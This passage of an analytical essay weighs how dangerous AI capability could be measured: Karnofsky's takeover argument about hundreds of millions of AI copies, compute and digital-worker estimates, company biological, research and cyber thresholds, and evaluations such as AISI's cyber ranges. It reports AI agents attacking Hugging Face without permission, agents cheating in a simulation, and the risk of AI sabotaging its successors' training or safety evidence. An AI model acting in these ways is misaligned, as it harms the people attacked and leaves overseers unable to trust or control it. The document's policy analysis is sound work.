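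Chip ownership matters to both scenarios. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, five American companies own over 70% of the world's AI computing power. A few executives acting quickly could therefore cut off most of the copies. But an AI that gained control inside one of those companies could run an enormous number of copies without renting any chips.

Karnofsky's argument also requires the copies to cooperate, even when they belong to rival companies. He responds to the suggestion that having many owners would produce a balance of power by saying that what matters is the total strength of AIs against that of humans. That is true only if the AIs side with each other against their owners, which people who trust in a balance of power doubt. There is little evidence so far on whether AIs with different owners would do this. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging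 Face in July 2026 coordinated without permission, but they all belonged to one company. In the simulated mathematics conference that Genewein and colleagues describe, some agents denounced others for cheating.

### The price and politics of 2036

A training run of 10³⁰ FLOP would be far beyond anyone's budget today. An Nvidia H100, the chip that analysts use as a standard unit, performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, so the run would take 2.8 × 10¹¹ chip-hours at full speed. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) cites reports that OpenAI spent $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025. OpenAI's capacity grew that year from the equivalent of roughly 400,000 H100s to 1.7 million. Together, the spending and capacity imply a price of about $2 per chip-hour. Rental prices have since risen by about 30%, so $2.50 is a fair current figure.

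At that price, the run would cost $700 billion if every chip worked at full speed. Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario *AI 2027*, assumes that a lab's chips achieve only about 30% of their rated speed, which would raise the cost to about $2.3 trillion. Worldwide capital spending on AI is approaching $1 trillion a year.

Epoch AI estimates that computing per dollar has historically improved by about 30% a year. Ten years at that rate would be a nearly fourteenfold improvement, which would bring the cost of Karnofsky's training run down to about $170 billion. OpenAI's president has testified that the company will spend $50 billion on compute in 2026. The run would still be expensive in 2036, but a government or one of the richest companies could conceivably pay for it.

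Karnofsky describes what happens next in less detail, and he says little about politics. The first company to build such an AI would probably lead its rivals by only a year or two. Its own government and rival governments would be unlikely to leave hundreds of millions of new workers under a private company's control. They might put the copies to work on drones, surveillance and mining, or try to sabotage a rival's AI before it was ready. This competition could slow a takeover by dividing the copies among hostile states. It could also make one easier, because a state that feared attack might build guarded sites with their own power supplies and fill them with AI. The copies could then use those sites as their headquarters.

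It would also be hard to find useful work for so many copies. A trading firm that received a million new employees overnight would have no jobs, managers or procedures for them. In a July 2026 report listed in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, Phil Trammell argues that even with millions of virtual researchers, progress may be limited by how well people and machines can divide the work, coordinate it and recombine the results. AI managers might help, but their own work would have to be divided and coordinated too. Much of the work would also have to wait for drug trials and factories, which extra designers cannot speed up.

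These difficulties weaken Karnofsky's prediction of explosive growth more than they weaken his central claim. Even a hundredth of the copies he estimates would be 3 million, more than the number of people in the American armed forces, including reserves.

### When each copy is expensive

Karnofsky's calculation assumes that a human-level copy takes little compute to run. Toby Ord, in his Forethought paper on inference scaling, points out that this assumption may fail if developers reach human level by having the model think much longer about each task. The chips that trained the model could then run far fewer copies, so the first human-level models would have less immediate effect on the world. If each copy took a hundred times as much compute to run, Karnofsky's 300 million copies would shrink to 3 million.

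For some models the penalty was much greater than a hundredfold. In December 2024, o3 cost $3,000 per ARC-AGI puzzle, so if a person solves ten puzzles an hour, o3 cost $30,000 to do an hour of human work.

The table below shows how many full-time workers, at 2,000 hours a year, the $700 billion of computing in Karnofsky's training run would pay for at different hourly prices. At $1 for an hour of human work, it would pay for 350 million workers for a year.

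| Source of the price | Cost of one hour of human work | Full-time workers for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky's assumption, a tenth of an H100 per copy | $0.25 | 1.4 billion |
| GPT-5 on software tasks, 2025 | $1 to $10 | 35 to 350 million |
| o3 on ARC-AGI puzzles, December 2024 | $30,000 | about 12,000 |
| The same puzzles after two years of typical price falls | about $180 | about 2 million |

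The GPT-5 prices come from Epoch AI, which estimates that the model uses 100,000 to a million tokens on a task that takes a person an hour, at $10 per million tokens. caseymilkweed, in *Compute as People*, an online newsletter, calculates that half an hour on an H100, which costs about $1.25 at current rental prices, replaces an hour of expert labour. Both figures apply only to tasks that models can already do, where prices are within a factor of about forty of Karnofsky's assumption, and possibly within a factor of four.

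The last row of the table uses a measurement by Luke Emberson and David Roodman, also at Epoch AI. They found that the cost of a given level of performance on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games of skill has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or thirteenfold a year. At that pace, a hundredfold penalty would disappear in less than two years, but the row is only a rough guide because ARC-AGI is a different kind of test.

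Ord's point therefore applies mainly to the first months after a human-level AI appears, when it is most expensive to run. Those months may matter a great deal, because they give governments a period when the AI exists but has few copies. That period could end without a new breakthrough, as the same model becomes cheaper to run.

However, fewer copies are not necessarily weaker. Although 300 million ordinary workers might design an airliner better than 3 million very thorough ones, the thorough ones might be better at finding a flaw in a bank's software, and the owner could use them for that.

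### Dividing a company's compute by the brain's

Karnofsky's argument is about copies running in 2036, but we can use similar arithmetic to estimate how many human equivalents a company can run now. One method is to divide the company's compute for running AI by an estimate of the human brain's compute.

The standard source for the brain's computing power is a report by Joseph Carlsmith, who consulted more than 30 experts. In his summary, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), he concludes that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to do any cognitive task the brain can do, given the right software. He gives less than a 10% chance that more than 10²¹ FLOP/s is needed.

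Carlsmith relies mostly on counting signals between brain cells:

1. The brain has about 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections through which its roughly 10¹¹ neurons signal to each other.
2. Each neuron fires about 0.1 to 1 times a second, so 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals cross synapses every second.
3. A simple model of what one signal does to the receiving neuron takes about 1 FLOP. Allowing up to 100 for possible complications gives a range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

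He thinks learning and the brain's other chemical and electrical signals probably fit within the same range, but neuroscientists know too little to be sure.

He also makes estimates by other methods. One scales up from image-recognition programs that do part of the visual cortex's work, and gives 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, on what he calls "very made-up" assumptions. Programs that imitate the retina give a higher range, 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ FLOP/s. A third method uses the brain's power supply of about 20 watts and the minimum energy that physics requires to erase information, and gives a maximum of about 7 × 10²¹ FLOP/s of ordinary computer arithmetic. He doesn't regard this as a strict limit, because the brain may not compute that way.

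Carlsmith compares the exercise to estimating how many bricks a bridge needs by looking at the only bridge in the area. If that bridge contains 100,000 bricks, 100,000 are enough, but a better design might use far fewer. His figure is likewise an estimate of what is probably sufficient, not of what an AI will use. He also stresses that hardware is the smaller part of the problem, since somebody still has to create the software.

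*How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (Denain, Ho and Sevilla, Epoch AI, 3 October 2025) applies the brain figure of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s to OpenAI. It estimates that OpenAI used the equivalent of 480,000 H100s to run its models. Because chips that serve users reach only 5–30% of their peak speed, it estimates that these performed about 10²⁵ FLOP a day. That is about 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s, or roughly 100,000 brains.

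The number of copies depends almost entirely on the estimate of the brain's computing power. At the low end of Carlsmith's main range, 10¹³ FLOP/s, OpenAI could run 12 million human equivalents, and at the high end only about 1,200. If matching a brain took 10²¹ FLOP/s, the company's entire capacity for running models would equal about a tenth of one person.

### Counting words instead

Denain and colleagues prefer to count the text a model produces and compare it with the pace of human thought. This method needs no estimate of the brain's computation, and it uses the efficiency of real models.

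They estimated GPT-5's daily output in two ways. First, the model probably uses 100 to 600 billion FLOP per token, so 10²⁵ FLOP would produce roughly 10 to 100 trillion tokens. Second, they assumed that ChatGPT sends about 4 billion messages a day at 4,000 tokens each and that outside developers add another quarter, for a total of 20 trillion tokens. Combining the two estimates gave a median of about 19 trillion tokens a day.

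The next step is to decide how many tokens equal a day of human work, and here their two methods disagree.

| Standard for a day's work | Tokens per eight-hour day | Digital workers at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Human thinking speed, about 380 words a minute | 240,000 | about 80 million |
| Tokens GPT-5 uses on METR's one-hour software tasks, times eight | 800,000 to 8 million | 2.4 to 24 million |

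The first method treats a token from GPT-5 as worth as much as a token of human thought. This can undercount or overcount digital workers, because GPT-5 translates a text with far fewer tokens than a translator's thinking would take but uses several times as many as a person on METR's tasks. Epoch AI combines the methods, and its median estimate is 7 million digital workers, with a 90% confidence interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. By comparison, the world's largest employer has 2.1 million staff.

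The published figures don't all agree. The abstract gives "tens of millions", and the article describes the brain-based count as about 500 times smaller than its own, although its own count of 7 million is only about 70 times the brain-based 100,000. A 500-fold gap would fit a count of around 50 million, so the article may contain remnants of an earlier calculation. Working hours explain part of the 70-fold gap. The brain-based count compares OpenAI's chips with brains that run all day and night, while the text-based count uses an eight-hour day. Using an eight-hour day for both raises the brain-based count to about 350,000 and reduces the gap to about 20-fold.

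These counts cover only tasks that the model can already do. OpenAI could not have replaced 7 million employees in 2025, because almost every job includes something GPT-5 did badly or could not do at all, and extra copies don't help with that. Multiplying a one-hour task by eight also assumes that a day's work is eight separate one-hour tasks. A programmer who spends the day tracing one fault through a large system is doing a single longer, harder task, and METR's time horizons show that models fail more often as tasks lengthen.

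The definition of a worker matters as much as the number of chips. 01.me's *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026), an independent analysis on a personal website, estimates that there were only about 6.8 million AI workers worldwide in early 2026, about the same as Epoch AI's median for OpenAI alone. It assumes that each worker produces 57.6 million tokens a month, twelve times what a person thinking at 380 words a minute would produce in twenty working days. One of its three methods starts from the roughly $90 billion a year that customers pay AI companies, so that method measures the work people buy, which can be much less than the chips could do.

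### The laboratories' chips in 2026

Epoch AI has since published better data on who uses how many chips, including rented ones. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about seventeenfold, from the equivalent of 103,000 H100s at the end of 2023 to 1.74 million at the end of 2025. About half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 went to running models for users.

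The last two columns below scale up the 2025 estimates to these chip counts, assuming that every laboratory uses half its chips to run models and that its models are as efficient as GPT-5. These assumptions are guesses, except for OpenAI's share.

| Laboratory | H100 equivalents, December 2025 | 90% interval | Brain-based count | Text-based count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 210,000 | 13 million |
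| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 190,000 | 12 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 140,000 | 9 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 120,000 | 7 million |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 74,000 | 4 million |

The intervals cover only the uncertainty about chips. The original estimate behind the text-based counts has a much wider range, so OpenAI's 13 million could be under one million or several hundred million. A laboratory could pause its research and use nearly all its chips to run copies, which would about double each count. Epoch AI expects the computing power of OpenAI and Anthropic to roughly quadruple during 2026.

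A count in FLOP/s is still incomplete, because the speed at which a chip can read its memory often limits how a large model runs. Dean considers 1,000 of the specialised chips he expects in 2027, running a model of 10 trillion parameters. If each chip holds the whole model and serves as many users as its memory allows, the chips can run 440,000 copies at 45 tokens a second, about five times the pace of human thought. If each set of ten chips holds the model between them and serves only ten users, the chips run 1,000 copies at 1,350 tokens a second, about 160 times human pace, but produce only a fifteenth as much text in total. An owner who wants to react to events within minutes therefore has to run far fewer copies, and Karnofsky's several hundred million copies could not all be fast as well.

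Counts based on memory have been rising faster than counts based on computing capacity. Epoch AI found that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. According to Epoch AI's summary, Jason Li, another researcher there, estimated in October 2026 that the memory shipped through 2027 could support 33 to 171 million agents at once with frontier models, or billions with efficient open ones. Those agents would be spread among chip owners worldwide, whereas Karnofsky's copies would begin under a single developer.

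## Company safety frameworks: novices, state programmes and research teams

The companies that run most of these copies have their own thresholds. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to define levels of risk they would treat as intolerable (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025, *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a framework that lists dangerous abilities and the precautions that go with them. The comparison groups in these frameworks are much smaller than a government. They include people who might misuse the model, such as a science graduate or a weapons team, and people whose work the model might take over, above all the company's own researchers.

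The frameworks are voluntary, and the companies revise them often. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached its ninth version on 8 July 2026. The OpenAI thresholds described below date from April 2025, and Google DeepMind's from September 2025.

### Biological and chemical weapons

Anthropic's framework has two capability levels for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2. CB-1 covers helping people with "basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate science degree, to make known weapons. CB-2 covers new weapons that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19. At that level a model can "functionally substitute" for expertise that perhaps a few hundred people in the world have. OpenAI draws a similar line between a High and a Critical level, and Google DeepMind has a single level.

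| Threshold | Who uses the AI | What the AI must do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, CB-1 | People with a basic technical background | Significantly help them make or obtain a known type of weapon and use it |
| OpenAI, High | Novices with basic relevant training | Give meaningful help with a known threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered |
| Google DeepMind | Actors with low to medium resources | Give enough help to add severe expected harm |
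| Anthropic, CB-2 | A team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes | Take the place of a world-leading specialist in making a new weapon |
| OpenAI, Critical | An expert, or nobody | Enable the expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or do the whole job through connected equipment |

In March 2025, Anthropic added a threshold to its policy for models that could "substantially uplift" the weapons work of moderately resourced states (Anthropic, 2026). The current policy no longer has this threshold. Its CB-2 level refers to the sorts of teams that real attackers could realistically have, which could include a small state's programme or a rich terrorist group.

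OpenAI measures help against the tools of 2021, and Anthropic's CB-2 level assumes a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Like the 2010 date in Google DeepMind's definition of superintelligence, these fixed dates keep the baseline from moving as AI improves. Suppose each new model made a novice 1.5 times as likely to succeed as the previous model did. Testers who compared each model only with its predecessor might find none of them alarming, yet after five models the novice would be 7.6 times as likely to succeed.

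The choice of group also determines how strong the defences must be. For known weapons, Anthropic recommends that developers be able to show that individuals and fairly small teams cannot get dangerous help by tricking the model or stealing it. For new weapons, the safeguards should hold against well-resourced and well-staffed attackers. For automated research, they should hold against teams backed by the strongest states and the developer's own chief executive. Anthropic recommends these standards for the whole industry but says it cannot commit to following them unilaterally.

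### Helping, replacing and defeating

Most of these thresholds measure how much an AI helps its user, which the literature calls "uplift". Testers measure it by comparing a person who has the AI with a similar person who does not. The AI's rank among experts hardly matters, because an AI that knows less than every professional virologist could still help a novice a great deal if it knows more than the novice and explains it well.

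The danger from AI's help depends on how many people receive it and how close they already were to success. In an invented example, 1,000 novices attempt something terrible and AI raises each one's chance of success from 0.1% to 1%, which adds nine successes on average. If five expert teams make the same attempt and AI raises each team's chance from 50% to 60%, it adds half a success on average. Real experts might attempt something far worse than novices could, but the example shows why a company might worry about novices first, even though each expert team is more dangerous than any single novice.

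Replacing someone is a harder test than making them faster, because the work has to succeed without them. The difference matters most when a project depends on people who may refuse to help. If only a few hundred specialists can design a certain weapon and nearly all of them would refuse to, even a well-funded programme may fail. Making those specialists faster doesn't solve that problem, but an AI that replaces them does. Forethought's worry about soldiers is similar, since a coup no longer needs their consent once machines can do their work.

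None of the weapons or research thresholds covers defeating an opponent who resists, which also depends on money, access and legal powers. A model can reach CB-2 without being able to outmanoeuvre a police force, because the team using it supplies the laboratory, the secrecy and the intent.

Anthropic comes closest to a contest in its threshold for "misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings", which concerns sabotage by the AI itself. The AI needs only a "moderate capacity" for independent action and subterfuge, but people must also rely on it heavily and give it extensive access to sensitive assets, so that it could plausibly make a later global catastrophe much more likely. Anthropic expects this to apply first to AI inside the major AI companies, where it could tamper with the training of its successors or with the evidence about their safety. Because the threshold depends on reliance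 and access, the same model could meet it in one company but not in another. This makes the threshold awkward to test in advance, but it covers access, which Ngo's notation leaves out.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Measuring uplift directly requires something like a drug trial, because no novices take part in a benchmark. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes such a trial, which ran from June to August 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work with the internet alone or with both the internet and language models. The participants attempted five hands-on tasks that together stood in for the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The assessors did not know who had used AI, and the researchers had registered their analysis plan beforehand.

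The main outcome was completing the core sequence of tasks. About 4 of the 77 people in the AI group (5.2%) managed it, against about 5 of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%), so the AI did not help on this measure.

The other results slightly favour AI. The AI group had a higher success rate on four of the five tasks. The largest gap was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without (*p* = 0.059, just short of the usual standard for statistical significance). When the researchers pooled the tasks afterwards, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a modest reduction) to 2.62 (more than a doubling).

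So few participants finished that the trial could detect only a very large effect on its main outcome. If AI had truly doubled the completion rate, from 6.6% to about 13%, a trial of this size would have missed the effect roughly 70% of the time. The result is good evidence that the AI of mid-2025 did not turn beginners into competent laboratory workers within a few weeks. It is much weaker evidence that the AI gave no help worth worrying about, particularly to someone with a year to spend.

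The age of the models is a bigger limitation. METR's time horizon for software tasks more than quadrupled in the year after the trial. Those gains may not carry over to laboratory work, where much of what stops a novice is a lack of manual skill. Even so, the trial is not enough to show that a model released a year later is safe.

Anthropic treats its recent models as having CB-1 capabilities and keeps filters on them that block dangerous requests, without waiting for a positive trial. This is reasonably consistent with the trial, because a company that waited for proof that its models help would be providing that help in the meantime.

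### Anthropic's findings on its two levels

The tests for CB-2 are meant to show whether a model can stand in for a rare specialist. Anthropic has so far concluded that its models cannot, but with decreasing confidence. In April 2026 it said Claude Mythos Preview fell short because of its limits in open-ended scientific reasoning, strategic judgement and sorting promising hypotheses from poor ones. In June, Anthropic put Claude Mythos 5 below CB-2 but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It added that without safeguards the model could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors".

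Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, again found that the model reached CB-1 but not CB-2. Anthropic reasoned that the limiting factor in developing new weapons is rare expert talent, which the model could not functionally replace. The company made this judgement "with some uncertainty" and gave Fable 5.1, the version for general use, the same biological safeguards as its predecessor.

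The June finding shows how much the difference between helping and replacing matters. A model that can significantly help well-resourced attackers would seem to meet a threshold that measures help to them, as Anthropic's 2025 threshold for state programmes did. Anthropic had revised its threshold for new weapons on 26 May 2026, weeks before it released Mythos 5, to "better track the threat model of concern".

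A suspicious reader will see a company raising its threshold as its model reached it, but there is also a good reason for the change. Experts already get some help from search engines, textbooks and ordinary software, so it is hard to set a threshold that counts any significant help to them, whereas the loss of a barrier is a definite event. I think this reason is sound, but the company should have kept asking the older question alongside the new one, because a well-resourced programme that already has its specialist still gains from a model that speeds up that person's work.

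Testing for replacement is also slow. *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an independent assessment of the public evidence, stresses that Anthropic's conclusion depends heavily on evaluations that take a lot of expert time. As far as its reviewers know, the newest automated test for CB-2 was an RNA sequence design task that Anthropic introduced with Claude Opus 4.8 in May 2026. Anthropic now releases a new model every month or two, so if the decisive evidence comes from specialists spending days with each one, testing will tend to fall behind or be cut back.

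### AI research: an assistant, a staff or a pace

For automated AI research, the companies compare the AI with their own employees, but on very different scales, from the work of one helper to the speed of the whole organisation.

| Threshold | Comparison with people | Comparison with past progress |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | As useful as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant | None |
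| OpenAI, Critical | One superhuman research scientist | A generation of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |
| Google DeepMind | Any team at Google that works on improving AI, at roughly comparable cost | Substantially faster than in 2020–2024, for example twice as fast |
| Anthropic | All its research scientists and engineers, at no more than five times the cost | Double the rate of progress |

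OpenAI's High level, like the novice thresholds, measures how much AI helps people, while the other comparisons with people measure its ability to replace them. Anthropic describes the underlying danger more broadly, as AI that can automate or dramatically speed up the work of "large, top-tier teams" in fields such as energy, robotics, weapons and AI itself. For now it tests only AI research, which it considers easier to assess. Its test resembles Google DeepMind's research-field standard for superintelligence, but compares AI with a real staff in one field rather than an ideal group in every field.

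The cost limits make the definition depend partly on the compute needed to run a model. A model that could do everything Anthropic's researchers do, but at ten times their cost, would not meet the first half of the company's test. But at the rate of price decline Epoch AI found, the model would fall to five times the researchers' cost in a little over three months, so the limit postpones the threshold only briefly.

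"Double the rate of progress" requires algorithms to improve more than twice as fast if compute growth doesn't speed up. Anthropic gives the example of a year in which training compute triples and algorithms become three times as efficient, so effective compute grows ninefold. Doubling that rate means fitting two such years into one, for 9 × 9 = 81-fold growth. AI researchers mostly improve the algorithms. If compute still only triples, the algorithms must supply the other factor of 27, which is three ordinary years of algorithmic progress in one. By the same arithmetic, OpenAI's fivefold pace, if kept up for a full year, would need nine ordinary years of algorithmic progress in one. The conversion is rough because OpenAI measures the time between generations of models, not effective compute.

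Anthropic also distinguishes doubling the rate of progress from doubling researchers' productivity, because twice the input need not give twice the progress. It compares the current pace with the pace it would expect without significant AI contributions, and with the fastest pace it has seen without them over at least three generations of models. It must also be plausible that automation, rather than extra staff or chips, explains much of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to speed up further if it continues.

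Anthropic's first research threshold used to be much lower. In the 2025 version of its policy, it was the ability to fully automate entry-level AI research. In February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached this threshold, but admitted that ruling it out was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it liked. Two weeks later, it published a complete rewrite of the policy, which dropped the entry-level threshold at about the time models were approaching it. The standard is now matching the whole research staff or doubling the pace of research. Anthropic does say in the current policy that earlier or more easily measured thresholds may be sensible, with lighter precautions.

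### A threshold that Anthropic says it has met

On 10 November 2026 Anthropic stated in an amended share prospectus that it had met its threshold for automated research (quoted in Zinner 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). It based this decision on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current models. A day earlier, Anthropic had written in the system card for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, that the model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain", and did not seem close to replacing its researchers.

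The two statements are compatible because the policy counts a doubling that the company will "observe or expect". Counting expectations makes sense because benchmark scores speed up only after the research that causes the change, so a company that waits for a completed trend will act late. Anthropic acknowledged in an earlier version of the filing that it had previously recognised a significant acceleration only afterwards.

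Outsiders can't easily check a company's expectations, however. METR had access to the unredacted version of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) from August, in which the company put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. According to Zinner, METR calculated from the report's figures that the factor was 1.97, and thought it plausible that the company had crossed the threshold by mid-July, though most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned against that. No measurement of research pace is accurate enough to separate 1.97 from 2. The redactions kept METR from discussing some material, including forecasts for future models, and the filing does not name the models, the expected acceleration or the date.

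The threshold also describes a whole company, including its staff, its chips and the models it expects to build, rather than any one AI. Another developer with the same model and a tenth of the chips might be far from a doubled pace. Meeting the threshold does not commit Anthropic to stop. The company plans ambitious security research, full logs of its AI development that other AI systems will search for problems, and outside review of its risk reports.

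### A short list or a general comparison

Each of these thresholds applies to a particular field. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that policy should likewise follow a few named capabilities and drop general comparisons with human beings. They worry most about AI that can act as a skilled hacker or virologist, and AI that can carry out AI research by itself.

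Defining danger by specific capabilities has clear advantages. AI abilities are uneven, so people could still be arguing over whether a model is "as capable as a human" years after it has become dangerous at one thing. Naming the capability also makes it easier to find a remedy. If the danger is that a model helps people make viruses, a developer can filter biological requests and a government can screen orders for DNA. Knowing that a model surpasses the median professional at most tasks would not tell either of them which safeguards to adopt. Companies already take this approach to cyberattacks too, and OpenAI applies the same High and Critical levels there.

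OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* sets five criteria for tracking a capability. The risk must be "plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable". These criteria keep the list of tracked capabilities short and practical, but they exclude any danger that nobody yet knows how to measure, and any that builds up slowly enough that people could correct it, whether or not they would.

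The companies do not agree on which dangerous capabilities to track. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from its tracked categories and left it to its other policies. Five months later Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation. One of them is presumably wrong, but tests of biology, hacking and research skills would not show which.

Raman and colleagues warn that a narrow list of advanced capabilities leaves out harms from present systems and slow damage to society, such as mass discrimination or the decline of democratic norms. Their first draft, in November 2024, covered only capabilities that malicious people might exploit. After an online workshop and feedback by email, they extended the final version to eight categories, including discrimination and economic disruption, though the longer list still covers only dangers that the workshop participants thought of.

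The best reply to Hendrycks and colleagues is therefore that a list can miss a danger nobody has named, and they partly support this point themselves. They include "unknown unknowns" that we cannot yet foresee among the weapons AI might make possible. They also define superintelligence, the development they most want states to deter, as AI "vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks". This comparison with humans is general because nobody can list in advance what such a system would invent.

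The research threshold fills part of this gap. One reason Anthropic gives for concentrating on AI research is that it could speed up AI progress until all the other threats "(and more)" arrive very quickly. A company that watches for automated research may therefore get some warning of dangers it has not named if they come from better models, but not if they come from many copies of an existing model. OpenAI had a category for hacking before its agents attacked Hugging Face, but a test of how well one agent hacks would not have shown that hundreds of them would organise themselves to do it.

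A general comparison is a poor trigger for any particular safeguard, but evaluators can use it to judge when their list of tests is likely to be out of date. If a model begins to outperform experts in many fields where it recently trailed them, it has probably also gained abilities that nobody has tested. Raman and colleagues recommend open-ended testing, in which people try to provoke harmful behaviour without a fixed checklist, to find risks that the literature has missed. It would be sensible to do more of this testing after a sharp rise on a broad measure.

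## Cyber attack: a scale from the lone hacker to the state service

Hacking is the one dangerous ability that experts have graded on a single scale, from a lone amateur to the strongest governments. The scale comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the American policy research organisation RAND (2024) on how AI companies could stop people stealing a model's weights. These are the model's learned parameters, and anyone who copies them can run the model. To decide whom the companies had to keep out, the researchers interviewed 32 experts, including national security officials and security staff at AI companies, and defined five classes of "operational capacity" (OC).

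| Class | People | Budget for one operation | Time | What they start with | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited professional expertise | Up to $1,000 | Several days | Nothing | Many hobbyists |
| OC2 | One broadly capable professional | Up to $10,000 | Several weeks | Their own tools | Many individual hackers |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, or one insider | Up to $1 million | Several months | Major attack infrastructure, or an insider's access | Well-known criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
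| OC4 | 100 people from several professions | Up to $10 million | A year | Vast infrastructure and state support, such as legal cover | Many intelligence agencies |
| OC5 | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of what is publicly known | Up to $1 billion | Years | State infrastructure built up over decades | The few operations that the strongest states care about most |

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) uses these definitions word for word in its study of how to protect research ideas. Each class also has a matching security level, so a company at level 3 can probably keep out an OC3 attacker. The classes therefore indicate what defence is needed, which a definition such as "smarter than any person" does not.

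The steps between levels are very uneven in hours of labour. An OC1 operation takes about 40 hours if "several days" means a working week, and an OC3 operation takes about 10,000 if "several months" means six. OC4 takes 200,000 hours, and OC5 takes six million if it lasts three years. In Ngo's notation, OC3 is roughly t = six months and n = 10, with hacking as the only task.

Unlike Ngo's notation, RAND's classes include money, equipment and legal protection, which explain much of the difference between a gang and an intelligence agency. An OC4 budget is only $100,000 per person, hardly more than a year's pay for a professional, so the agency must already own most of what it uses. RAND notes that one more operation costs such a state far less than building the capability did. An AI that hacked as well as a hundred professionals would still fall short of OC4 if its owner had no state backing.

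### What "state-level" means here

The classes describe operations, and one organisation can run operations of very different sizes. An intelligence agency that lets one officer spend a fortnight on a target is running an OC2 operation. RAND tells readers to follow a class's definition where its title conflicts with it. The leading cyber powers can each run more than 100 operations a year at OC4, but only a handful at OC5. American spy agencies ran 231 cyber operations in 2011. North Korea's entire investment in cyber operations is allegedly $400 million to $800 million, less than the maximum budget of a single OC5 operation.

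"As good as a state hacker" can therefore mean almost anything from OC2 upwards. The phrase also leaves out the number of operations. A company running a thousand copies of an OC3 model could attack a thousand targets at once, which no criminal group could do, but each attack would still rank as OC3.

The top of the scale is less reliable than the bottom. The experts agreed much more about what OC1 to OC3 attackers can do than about OC4 and OC5, and several national security specialists told the researchers that the vast majority of the top-class attacks they knew of had never become public. Anyone who claims that an AI has reached OC5 is therefore comparing it with attacks that few outsiders have seen.

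### Putting AI on the scale

No one appears to have published an agreed class for any particular AI model. Some researchers have used the classes to sort human attackers when estimating how much AI adds to the harm from ransomware or attacks on infrastructure. Others have used them to define a future kind of AI, the "highly autonomous cyber-capable agent", which could run a whole operation at OC3 or above for weeks or months without supervision.

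They set the bar at OC3 because groups of that size can already do strategic damage, as criminals did in 2021 when they attacked Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company. In early 2026 they extended existing trends in task length and estimated that such an agent would arrive between 2028 and 2030, which they called a rough sketch. Besides hacking, the agent would have to pay for its own computers and coordinate its copies, so it would arrive only when the slowest of these skills to develop was good enough.

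The best public measurements of the hacking part come from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, estimates how long a task can be before a model's success rate drops below 80%. Task length is the time a human expert would need, as in METR's time horizons. Claude Sonnet 4.5's limit was 16 minutes. AISI timed people on just over a third of its tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest.

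In November 2025 AISI estimated that this horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and leaving out any single model kept it between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then did much better than either trend predicted. AISI does not know whether they mark a faster trend or a one-time jump.

The test's tasks are also too short to measure these two models fully. Only six would take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 did the same on five. It solved the sixth every time once AISI lifted its limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. AISI keeps the limit to compare models over time, but says that results under it understate what the models can do. Without the limit, success rates are too high to calculate a horizon.

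### A simulated company network

AISI therefore also uses "cyber ranges", simulated networks that a model must attack from beginning to end. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. A second range, Cooling Tower, involves a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

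In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the company range. AISI found that it completed 22 of the 32 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reported that GPT-5.5 finished the range soon afterwards, in two of its ten attempts. The table shows in how many of its ten attempts each model finished the range.

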